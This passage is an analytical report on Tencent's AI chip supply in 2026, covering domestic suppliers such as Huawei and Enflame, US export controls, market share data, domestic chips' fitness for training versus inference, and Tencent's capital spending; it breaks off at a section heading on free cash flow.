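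Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about logic dies, calculating that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die Chinese fabs could produce. Without new foreign HBM, however, they expected only about 300,000, a fifth of Epoch AI's total. The two studies roughly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support, though not independently, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data. Their totals differ because Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory, which Huawei then designed the 950PR around, as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

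Huawei's plans also seem to have grown. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company planned for at most 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, including stock (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 were consistent with the higher figure. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) cites data from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in those six months. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship another 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is a steep increase, but Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei had sent customers only samples of the 950PR in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half. Mitchell's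 forecast of more chips month by month fits this schedule.

### Tencent's likely suppliers

Huawei is the most likely source of most of Tencent's domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders already received from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others, but does not break down the orders by customer. Huawei is also the only Chinese supplier with enough volume to supply a large increase at several internet companies at once. Even so, Tom's Hardware expected Huawei's planned 750,000 950PR chips to fall short of demand.

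Enflame's connection with Tencent is much better documented, because the chip designer had to disclose its main customers to list its shares in Shanghai in September 2026. Tencent accounted for 33% of Enflame's revenue in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 84% in 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research. Tencent also owned about a fifth of the company before the listing, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Gets Shanghai Bourse’s Go-Ahead for USD888 Million IPO*, and 17.95% afterward, according to The Standard's *Tencent backed Enflame to debut in Shanghai on Friday*. A Tencent unit bought about RMB 248 million of the new shares.

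Tencent depends less on Enflame than these percentages suggest. Enflame's 2025 revenue was RMB 990 million, according to Caixin (2026), so its sales to Tencent came to about RMB 830 million, or roughly 1% of Tencent's capex that year. Enflame forecast revenue of RMB 2.3 billion to RMB 3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of it came from Tencent, it would equal less than 2% of Tencent's capex over the same months. Capex covers much more than chips, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make Enflame the main source of Tencent's chips. The Next Web's *Tencent-backed Enflame wins approval for an $888m IPO* puts Enflame's share of the Chinese market at barely 1%.

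According to its prospectus, Enflame cannot supply enough chips to meet Tencent's demand, so production rather than orders limits its sales. American Affairs reports that SMIC agreed in late 2025 to give Enflame and several other designers limited capacity, with more to follow in 2026. The packaging company Tongfu and a unit of the chip manufacturer Hua Hong bought shares in Enflame's listing. Their investments may indicate where Enflame hopes to have more of its chips made, though neither investment proves that a production contract exists.

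The evidence that Cambricon and Hygon supply Tencent is weaker. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) cites a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence in which many Chinese technology executives said they were evaluating chips from the two companies. Those evaluations may not lead to orders, and the survey does not identify Tencent as a buyer. Patel and colleagues name ByteDance, not Tencent, as an important customer of Cambricon. Both chipmakers are much smaller than Huawei. IDC's market shares imply that Cambricon shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026 and Hygon about 60,000, across all customers.

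T-Head shipped about 140,000, more than either, but it belongs to Alibaba, Tencent's rival in cloud computing. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) also lists Tencent among companies with their own custom AI chips, but gives no volume for them.

### Fabs in neighbouring countries

The obvious candidates for the neighbouring countries that Tencent's management mentioned in May are Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung make advanced processors for other companies. A mainland Chinese executive would be unlikely to describe Taiwan as a country, but Dolphin Research's summary of the call uses only the word "nearby", which could include Taiwan. Japan, Singapore and Malaysia also have fabs, which mainly make less advanced chips.

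US rules restrict this supply even though the fabs are outside the United States, because the fabs use American equipment. According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), China may not receive certain chips made with such equipment, wherever the fab is. For AI chips, the performance limits are the same as those for Nvidia's products. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told fabs to presume that processors made on a 16-nanometre or finer process exceed the limits, unless an approved designer or packaging company confirms that they do not.

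A second restriction depends on who designed the chip. The United States keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. According to American Affairs, Biren, MetaX, Enflame, Moore Threads and Sophgo cannot use TSMC because of the list. The phone maker Xiaomi is not subject to this ban, and TSMC still makes its most advanced phone processors.

A neighbouring fab could therefore make AI chips for Tencent without a special licence only if the designer was not on the list and the chips stayed below the performance limits. A designer could stay below the limits by making a smaller or slower chip, much as Nvidia did with the H20. Foreign fabs can also help indirectly, because every phone processor that TSMC makes for a Chinese company leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

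Patel and colleagues report that Huawei earlier obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through Sophgo. Huawei depended on this stock in 2024 and 2025. Nothing connects Tencent's remark with such purchases, but they show why it matters that Tencent did not name the fabs. A lawful arrangement for weaker chips could continue for years, while the United States could stop an unlawful one as soon as it found out.

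### Shipments and market share

Chinese suppliers gained market share in 2026. The shares below are by number of chips. The 2025 shares come from figures that Tom's Hardware took from the Chinese news site Guancha, and the 2026 shares come from IDC.

| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55.0% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20.3% | 28% |
| T-Head | 6.6% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 2.9% | 5% |
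| Kunlunxin | 2.9% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2.1% | 3% |

The five Chinese companies in the table supplied 47% of the chips in the first half of 2026. Smaller Chinese designers and AMD together supplied another 19%, so the total domestic share was between 47% and 66%, compared with about 41% in 2025. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they did a year earlier.

The total number of chips rose much less. IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. GPUs fell 26% to 991,000, while other AI chips rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million. These percentages imply a total of about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025, so the market grew by only about 5%. Nvidia shipped some 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while other suppliers shipped some 640,000 more. About five-sixths of the other suppliers' increase therefore only replaced lost Nvidia shipments.

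Counting chips also overstates the gain, because a typical domestic chip does less work than the Nvidia chips that leading American companies buy. The gap depends on the task and the Nvidia model, and IDC did not say which models made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. That number is surprising because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share of the Chinese market was zero. Baptista and Pan say the count may include smuggled chips.

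TrendForce, another market research firm, is far more optimistic. It expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45%, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025, it had expected only about 50%. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), citing Chinese media, reports that TrendForce also expects shipments to rise 83% to 5 million.

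This is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures. By IDC's count, all Chinese companies shipped at most 1.3 million chips in the first half of 2026, so they would need to ship at least 3.7 million in the second half to reach 5 million. IDC expects the entire market, including foreign chips, to grow 19% in 2026, from 4 million chips to less than 4.8 million. The two firms probably count different things, and TrendForce may leave out chips that entered China unofficially. IDC's half-year figures are better evidence of what customers had received by the summer.

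The executives in the Bloomberg Intelligence survey planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic chips over the next 12 months, up from 30% at the time of the survey. Government pressure partly explains these plans, so the plans do not show that the chips would be available or that buyers preferred them.

### Demand and prices

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, estimated that demand for AI computing power in China rose 417% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while supply rose 128%, according to Caixin. At those growth rates, if supply had equaled demand in early 2025, it would have met only 44% of demand a year later.

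The demand figure is the less reliable of the two, because nobody can directly observe computing that customers wanted but did not get. Some customers may also have asked several suppliers for the same capacity. But other evidence supports the figure. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) reports that Chinese AI services processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. New chips alone could hardly have supported such growth in six months, so companies must also have been processing more tokens per chip.

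Providers still had to turn customers away. According to a summary of Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026), Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April, and Tencent Cloud imposed periodic quotas on heavy users. The summary attributes part of the shortage to AI agents, which can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Between April and July, Alibaba and the model developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI paused or limited new subscriptions for individuals.

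Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in two months, according to a September Reuters report relayed by CNews. Huawei was asking more than RMB 250,000 ($37,260) for a card with the 950DT, nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. The price of the 950PR had risen from about RMB 60,000 at the start of the year to more than RMB 80,000. The older 910C also rose, from about RMB 90,000 to more than RMB 110,000, although chips normally become cheaper once a successor is on sale.

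The report attributes the price increases to the worldwide shortage of HBM and the extra cost of buying it on the grey market. The increases therefore reflect higher costs as well as strong demand. They are still evidence against the chip shortage easing, because customers were paying more for chips that had been on the market for months.

Chipmakers' profits are ambiguous for the same reason. Semafor reports that profits at Chinese chipmakers rose 2,850% in the first half of 2026. An increase that large requires a very low starting point, and higher prices raise profits just as higher output does. In the third quarter, CXMT's revenue was about seven times its level a year earlier, which its president attributed to stronger prices as well as new capacity. SMIC's revenue rose 6.1% from the previous quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. That figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, but it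 suggests that the company's total output was growing steadily rather than explosively.

Revenue at the newer designers is better evidence that more AI chips were reaching customers. MetaX reported RMB 1.5 billion for the third quarter, 367% more than a year earlier, and Moore Threads reported RMB 1.55 billion, nearly 19 times as much as a year earlier. Price increases of 20% to 50% are too small to explain that growth. By September, Jon Peddie Research thought the bottlenecks had eased somewhat but still described fab capacity and components as critical.

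### Tencent's own supply

Tencent followed the same pattern, saying on its August 2026 results call that it was still working through capacity constraints in its cloud business. Lau added that Tencent could resell some of the computing equipment it had ordered a couple of months earlier for over 30% more than it had paid. He meant this to reassure investors about the spending, but it also implies that the market had tightened since the May forecast, or at least that prices had risen sharply.

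Mitchell said on the same call that Tencent would have enough GPUs and ASICs to expand its rental business towards the end of the year and into 2027. In May he had said supply would increase through the rest of 2026, so most of the benefit to outside customers was now expected to come late in that period.

Some of the additional supply had arrived by November. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) quotes Ma as saying that cloud revenue had grown faster partly because Tencent "allocated more compute to Model as a Service and GPU rental". Model as a Service means selling access to AI models that run on Tencent's servers. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that Mitchell said at the time that the cloud business mainly did inference, and that Tencent's more efficient models needed a "surprisingly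 limited number" of domestic chips. The extra capacity for customers may therefore have come from better software as well as new chip deliveries.

Tencent could also get more chips while smaller companies went without, because it could afford to order early and pay in advance. Moonshot AI had to piece together capacity from several cloud providers to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to Semafor. Some of the apparent growth in supply may therefore be Tencent getting a larger share of chips that were still scarce.

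ITHome's *腾讯：更多企业转向国产芯片，将助推国内供应链建设提速* (2026), a report on Tencent's November call, describes the supply of computing power as a continuing constraint on the company's AI business. A new US rule on rented foreign capacity had just tightened that constraint. Management called equipment prices relatively high and expected them to be clearly lower by 2028.

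## Which AI work can domestic chips do?

Domestic chips can run trained language models, including Tencent's largest, but there is much less evidence that they can train one of that size. On Tencent's results call in November 2026, Mitchell said the AI services driving cloud growth could run on domestic chips. The Straits Times reported that Lau expected new US restrictions to slow the training of Tencent's next model. Both can be right because training and inference have different hardware requirements.

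### What training requires

*Hy4 preview*, Tencent's published description of an early version of Hy4, reports that the model has 770 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

A chip does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to produce a token. Training takes about six for each token, because the chips must also work backwards from each error to find how every active parameter should change.

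Training also needs more memory than inference. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For a model the size of Hy4, that comes to 12.3 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 96 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Inference can run with one byte per parameter, or 0.77 terabytes.

The chips in a training run combine their corrections to the model at every step, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of the whole run. Inference on a large model also uses several chips together, but each group of chips can serve different users without exchanging data with the other groups.

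Failures matter more in training for the same reason. A failed inference server interrupts only its own users, but a failed chip can stop a whole training run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. If each chip failed once in three years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would have about nine failures a day.

Some hardware faults corrupt results without stopping the computation. *HyScale* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Tencent's Hunyuan team, explains that engineers need to rerun a training step and get bit-for-bit identical results to trace faulty hardware. Inference software that the researchers examined did not guarantee identical results, so they had to change the method for training.

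Inference can also use shorter numbers. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, and a chip with circuits for 8-bit numbers can process them faster. Training is more sensitive to rounding because it adds up many tiny corrections. The *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* from vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs language models, reports a test of Hy4 inference on AMD chips. Keeping the experts in 8 bits instead of converting them to 16 reduced the memory for parameters from 196 to 109 gibibytes per chip and raised output by 13% to 23%. The model's score on a mathematics test did not change.

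### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so it can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and must fetch the active parameters again for each token. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor) usually limits decode.

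Both versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 do 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second (1 PFLOPS), according to Epoch AI, but the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory and the 950DT reads 4. The table applies those speeds to a model the size of Hy4, at one byte per parameter.

| Task | Time for arithmetic | Time to fetch parameters, 950PR | Time to fetch parameters, 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 980 ms | 480 ms | 190 ms |
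| Write one token | 0.1 ms | 31 ms | 12 ms |

The prompt row assumes that the 10,000 tokens together use every expert. The model would not fit on one chip, but in the ideal case, adding chips shortens all these times by the same factor.

The 950PR and 950DT read the prompt equally fast, because arithmetic is the slowest step on both. The 950DT is about two and a half times as fast at writing the answer (decode), so the 950PR's slower memory is a drawback mainly at that stage.

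In practice, AI services generate answers for many users at once, so each read of the model's weights from memory can serve several of them. Each conversation also takes up its own memory, so memory capacity limits how many users a server can handle.

Measurements on Huawei hardware show the same split. vLLM's *Hy3-preview* describes a test of Tencent's earlier model on a server with 16 Ascend processors. Each 910C chip has two dies, so if each die counts as one processor, the server is equivalent to eight 910Cs. The wait for the first token rose from 0.5 seconds for a prompt of 1,024 tokens to 2.6 seconds for one of 16,384. Each later token took about 30 milliseconds regardless of prompt length.

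That was still far slower than the memory allows, since eight 910Cs could fetch Hy3's 21 billion active parameters at 16 bits in less than 2 milliseconds. Most of the 30 milliseconds must have gone to other things, such as software overhead and exchanges between chips. vLLM warns that nobody had tuned the test for speed, so better software could probably cut some of that time.

### Domestic chips and Nvidia's

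Chip comparisons can mislead if they mix number formats, because the same chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. The table gives 16-bit speeds for every chip and 4-bit speeds for the newest ones.

The speeds and memory sizes of the 910C and Nvidia's GB200 are system totals from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) divided by the number of chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists the specifications of Hygon's K100 AI. The H200's speed is the H100's, from *Mecellem Models* (2026), because the two have the same processor. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) gives the H200's memory, and vLLM's *Hy3* (2026) gives the memory of a later version of the H20. The H20's speed is an estimate based on Goel's statement that the H200 is about six times as powerful. The Ascend 950's 16-bit speed is assumed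 to be half its 8-bit speed.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.60 | – | 128 | 3.2 | *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*; Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | Epoch AI |
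| Hygon K100 AI | 0.20 | – | 64 | 0.9 | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* |
| Nvidia H20 | about 0.16 | – | 141 (H20-3e) | – | Goel; vLLM |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | – | 141 | – | *Mecellem Models*; *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.25 (GB200) | 13.5 (B300) | 192 (GB200) | 8.0 | *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*; Epoch AI |

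By these figures, the 910C performs arithmetic nearly four times as fast as the H20 and about 60% as fast as the H200. Tencent could therefore replace H20s with Huawei chips without losing arithmetic speed, but it would lose speed by replacing H200s.

How far Chinese chips trail Nvidia's best depends on the job. A B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations as an Ascend 950, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so the 950DT competes best at decode. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026, raises the bandwidth to 22 terabytes a second.

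Epoch AI calculated that the 950DT and the B300 might offer equal bandwidth per dollar if they cost $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. At the $37,260 that Huawei was reportedly asking in September, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Tencent could not legally import a B300, so the comparison is more useful for judging its costs relative to American competitors than for understanding its choices.

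The table lists only peak speeds. *Mecellem Models* describes one training run in which H100s reached a median of 18.7% of their theoretical speed, even with Nvidia's own software.

### How many domestic chips match one Nvidia system?

Nvidia sells 72 GB200 GPUs as a single system, the NVL72. How many 910Cs it takes to match it depends on what the work needs most.

| What has to match | 910Cs needed |
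|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 270 |
| Memory bandwidth | 180 |
| Total bandwidth of links between chips | 162 |
| Memory size | 108 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, exceeds Nvidia's NVL72 on all four measures. But its total link bandwidth is misleading because each 910C can send only 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, while each Nvidia GPU can send 0.9. Splitting a job over 270 chips instead of 72 also requires more exchanges between them, so the processors may sit idle waiting for data.

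Software can change the number of chips needed just as much. If the Nvidia system reached 40% of its peak speed and Huawei's reached only 25%, matching the Nvidia system's actual speed would take 432 Huawei chips, more than a CloudMatrix contains.

Power is a separate limit. If a 910C drew half as much power as a GB200 GPU, 270 of them would still need almost twice as much as the Nvidia system, before counting the extra switches and optical links. An operator with a fixed electricity supply would get less computing from Huawei's chips than from Nvidia's, however many Huawei could deliver.

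Huawei's newer system has a harder networking problem. ITHome's *阶跃星辰开源 Step 5 Preview 权重，华为昇腾、沐曦、壁仞等首发支持* reports that Huawei started its first 1,024-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD on 15 October 2026 and said it performed as well as advanced foreign systems. At 4-bit precision it does 2,000 PFLOPS, about as much as two racks of 72 B300s each. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, but Epoch AI notes that this does not guarantee the same speed to every other chip. In the full 8,192-chip design, data between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested.

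Serving a mixture-of-experts model may suit such a system better than training does. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each holds only a few. Huawei says 96% of the resulting messages are two bytes long, so how quickly a chip can send a message matters more than the capacity of each link. Epoch AI considers the approach credible but says there is too little evidence from real services to conclude that it makes up for the weaker chips.

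### Software written for Nvidia

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A model's code calls kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA kernels do not run on Huawei or Cambricon chips, so someone must write replacements, check that their results match the originals' and then make them fast. Huawei has offered its own platform, CANN, since 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

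Cambricon recently adapted a small model from the Chinese company SenseTime for its chips, according to ITHome's *寒武纪 Day 0 完成商汤 SenseNova Loop-9B 适配*. The model passes data repeatedly through some of its layers, which the existing serving software was not designed to handle. Cambricon's engineers rewrote the loop as 56 consecutive steps that share the original 32 layers' parameters. They reused kernels from earlier work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had a software agent generate a new kernel for an unusual calculation.

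This kind of reuse and automation lets chipmakers announce support for a model on the day it comes out, which they call "Day 0" adaptation. MetaX says its tools have cut the work from weeks to hours. The announcement usually means that the model runs and gives acceptable answers, but it provides little information about speed or cost. Global Times notes that every type of chip still needs its own tuning, and that CAICT considers it costly to move models between chips because each maker's software is relatively closed.

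Training requires further work, as HyScale illustrates. Models such as Hy4 save computation on long texts by choosing a limited number of earlier tokens to use for each new one. Standard training software scored every earlier token and stored all the scores, which took 32 gibibytes per GPU for a single layer, although the final choices took only 64 mebibytes. Deng and colleagues wrote kernels that discard most scores immediately and reuse the choices later in the training step. On 512 H20s, the kernels made training GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, 2.07 times as fast with texts of a million tokens.

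Tencent thus doubled the useful output of chips it already had. To do the same training on domestic chips, it would need equivalent kernels for each chip design, and it would start with fewer tools. This is a reason to keep using Nvidia chips for training as long as they last, even where a domestic chip's specifications look adequate.

### Models that run on domestic chips

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the best-known case of a leading Chinese model running on Huawei hardware. Anue's *「國芯+國模」* reports that DeepSeek had validated a method of spreading V4's experts across Ascend chips. Huawei's systems ran the larger version with a latency of 20 milliseconds. If that is the time per output token, the speed would be about 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek expected to cut the price of that version considerably once systems with the Ascend 950 went on sale in volume.

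All of this concerns inference. Global Times' *Chinese LLM firms embrace domestic chips, speeding up AI growth* also describes Huawei's support for V4 as inference support, but it quotes an industry analyst who concluded that China could now train its best models entirely on domestic chips.

*國產算力突圍重塑產業競爭邏輯* (Zhang Yifei, 2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, presents DeepSeek's V4 as the first Chinese model to use domestic chips for both training and inference. It gives no details of any training run, and its technical argument is about inference. DeepSeek may have done some training on Ascend chips, but the article is not good evidence that it did.

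According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may have improved since then, but the episode shows that a chip that runs a model well can still be unable to train it.

Two later announcements follow the same pattern, and neither covers training. StepFun's Step 5 Preview ran on the new 1,024-chip SuperPoD in October. In November, Huawei offered inference for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on the day Moonshot released it. ITHome's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026) says Huawei's team had prepared for the release, building on its work for the previous Kimi model.

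Some Chinese developers have trained models on domestic chips. Huawei trained its Pangu language models on Ascend chips, and had the advantage of designing both. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* describes an image generator trained entirely on Hygon chips. The developers used 224 K100 AIs in 56 servers, and needed help from the server maker Sugon to update the software and fix individual operations. Combining corrections to the model across the servers slowed training significantly.

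The 224 Hygon chips together have the peak 16-bit speed of about 44 H100s. The project shows that they can handle a complete training run, but training a leading language model takes thousands of chips or more. Slow connections and failures cause much more trouble at that scale.

### Tencent's models and cloud services

Tencent has planned for this division of work since at least 2023. That November, Lau said Tencent would reserve its best chips for training and look for domestic ones for inference, DIGITIMES reports. In May 2025, he told analysts that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models and could meet growing inference needs partly with other chips, including ones available in China (Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*).

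Tencent made its broadest statement in September 2025, when Qiu Yuepeng, the president of Tencent Cloud, said that it had "fully adapted to mainstream domestic chips" (RCR Wireless, *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips*, 2025). Qiu was talking about the cloud's computing infrastructure, so his statement means that customers could use such chips there, but it doesn't show how well Tencent's own models ran on them.

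Tencent has published little about which AI work domestic chips can do. Its description of Hy4 preview gives instructions for GPUs and does not mention a domestic chip. Most of the technical detail comes from other organisations. MetaX lists Tencent's models among those it has adapted, and FlagOS, an open-source project that moves models between kinds of chip, has released a version of Hy3 for Hygon chips.

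FlagOS compared that version with the original on Nvidia chips. The Hygon version's answers were nearly as good. It scored 63.8 on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 66.2 for the original, and the two were within half a point of each other on two easier tests. FlagOS did not publish speeds, which would matter more to Tencent's costs.

Hy4 is harder to run on older Huawei hardware. vLLM's *Hy4-preview (Experimental)* gives instructions for the same type of 16-processor server as in the Hy3 test. An 8-bit version of the model takes up 762 GB of the server's 1,024 GB of memory. The software uses some of the rest, leaving room for a text of only about 1,000 tokens. Two servers can handle 96,000 tokens. Tencent advertises a limit of one million, which a single server with eight AMD chips reached, according to vLLM's other guide.

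vLLM does not recommend its Ascend version for commercial use. Tencent may have better software of its own, and the 950DT has more memory than the 910C, so this is weak evidence about what Tencent can do internally. It does show that the ability to load Hy4 on a domestic chip is some way from a competitive service.

Tencent has not disclosed which chips trained Hy4. The HyScale paper says Tencent uses the system for large-scale training in production, but describes tests only on Nvidia's H20 and H800. This suggests that Nvidia hardware remained central to training in late 2026, though it does not rule out some use of domestic chips.

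Mitchell's statement of 18 November was about inference. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that he said the main drivers of cloud revenue were WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, and paid access to models, and that the computing for both could run on domestic chips. Mitchell said "could", so it is unclear how much of that computing already did. Lau was more cautious, saying Chinese chips "should cope" with inference, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*.

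Mitchell could be right that Tencent needs surprisingly few domestic chips if it uses a smaller model. WorkBuddy processed more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.2 billion a second. Hy4 flash, a smaller version of Hy4, has about 12 billion active parameters, according to ITHome's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. By a rough calculation, if Ascend 950s averaged 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, handling all those tokens would take about 93,000 chips with Hy4 flash and about 380,000 with the full Hy4.

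Both numbers fall sharply if the service can reuse earlier calculations. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at each step, and a server can cache the results instead of recalculating them. If the daily total includes cached tokens and they make up 90% of it, the calculation gives about 9,000 chips for Hy4 flash and 38,000 for Hy4. Tencent's prices suggest that the saving is large. ITHome's *腾讯混元：Hy4 系列模型单日 Tokens 调用量首次突破 100 万亿* lists RMB 0.02 per million cached tokens for Hy4 flash, against RMB 0.5 for new input.

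The estimate leaves out busy hours and the memory limits on decode, both of which would raise it. Even so, Mitchell's claim is plausible for a small model with heavy caching, but much less plausible if most users need the full Hy4 to process new material.

Mitchell's explanation also left out GPU rental, which Ma had credited with part of the cloud growth. Tencent chooses the models and software for its own services, so it can adapt them to the chips it has. Rental customers bring their own programs, often written for CUDA, and some want to train models. Lau acknowledged that the new restrictions could affect GPU rental, and said Tencent could no longer offer high-end GPUs itself outside China, though it might work with partners.

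## How much did Tencent spend, and where did the money come from?

Tencent recorded capital expenditure of RMB 166.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Between April and September it also paid suppliers about RMB 137 billion in advance for computing. The money came from its existing businesses, its cash reserves and new debt. Tencent went from net cash of RMB 146.9 billion at the end of March to net debt of RMB 13.7 billion at the end of September.

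### Capex by quarter

The table gives capex as Tencent recorded it, in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.5 | 31.9 | 1.2 |
| Second | 19.1 | 52.8 | 2.8 |
| Third | 13.0 | 81.4 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 19.6 | – | – |
| Total | 79.2 | 166.2 (nine months) | – |

The multiples are so high partly because capex was low in 2025. It had reached RMB 36.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to TechNode's *Tencent raises $1.27 billion in offshore yuan bonds as AI spending slows* (2025). Tencent did not exceed that level until the second quarter of 2026, and its capex in the third quarter was higher than in all of 2025.

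Analysts had forecast spending of RMB 55.4 billion for the third quarter, according to World Journal's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣*, only 5% more than in the second. Actual spending was 47% above their forecast. They had evidently not read Mitchell's "substantial increase" as a promise of another jump this large.

If the fourth quarter matches the third, capex for 2026 will be about RMB 248 billion, or $37 billion at the exchange rate used by The Business Times. That would be 3.1 times the 2025 total. The second half would come to RMB 163 billion, nearly twice the first half's total.

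Tencent spent RMB 87 billion more in nine months than in all of 2025, and RMB 106.6 billion more than in the first nine months of 2025. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) mistakenly gave the larger figure as the increase over all of 2025.

### Why reports give different figures for one quarter

Most of the other disagreements arise because Tencent publishes one figure for the capex it records and another for the capex it pays for, and counts prepayments for compute separately from both.

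Suppose Tencent orders a server for RMB 1 million in May and pays RMB 400,000 at once. The server arrives in August, and Tencent pays the remaining RMB 600,000 in October. Tencent would record a prepayment of RMB 400,000 in the second quarter, capex of RMB 1 million in the third, and a payment of RMB 600,000 in the fourth. A journalist could correctly report any of these amounts as money Tencent spent on the server.

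The amount Tencent pays in a quarter can differ greatly from the capital expenditure it records. For the last quarter of 2025, GMT8 Press' *In the fourth quarter of 2025, capital expenditure was 22.4 billion yuan* (2026) used the amount paid, RMB 22.4 billion, while Tencent recorded RMB 19.6 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, Huxiu reported that capex payments rose 225% from a year earlier, to RMB 65.1 billion, while recorded capex rose more than 500%. Both growth rates are right, because Tencent had paid about RMB 20 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but recorded only RMB 13 billion.

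Tencent's capex payments and its recorded capex are closer over a longer period. It paid RMB 161.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, within 3% of the capex it recorded.

The prepayments for compute are in addition to those payments. Tencent counts the prepayments in its operating cash flow, along with wages and payments from customers. Companies normally classify payments for their own equipment as investment, so some of the prepayments may be for computing capacity that Tencent will rent. Tencent has not said how much is for equipment and how much is for rented capacity.

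If Tencent prepaid for servers, their cost will appear in capex when they arrive, even though Tencent paid some of the cash in 2026. If it prepaid for rented capacity, the payments will never appear in capex, so capex understates Tencent's AI spending. Tencent's costs of operating its technical infrastructure, excluding depreciation, doubled to RMB 15.2 billion in the second quarter. More rented computing could explain the increase, but so could higher electricity and bandwidth bills.

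### Free cash flow

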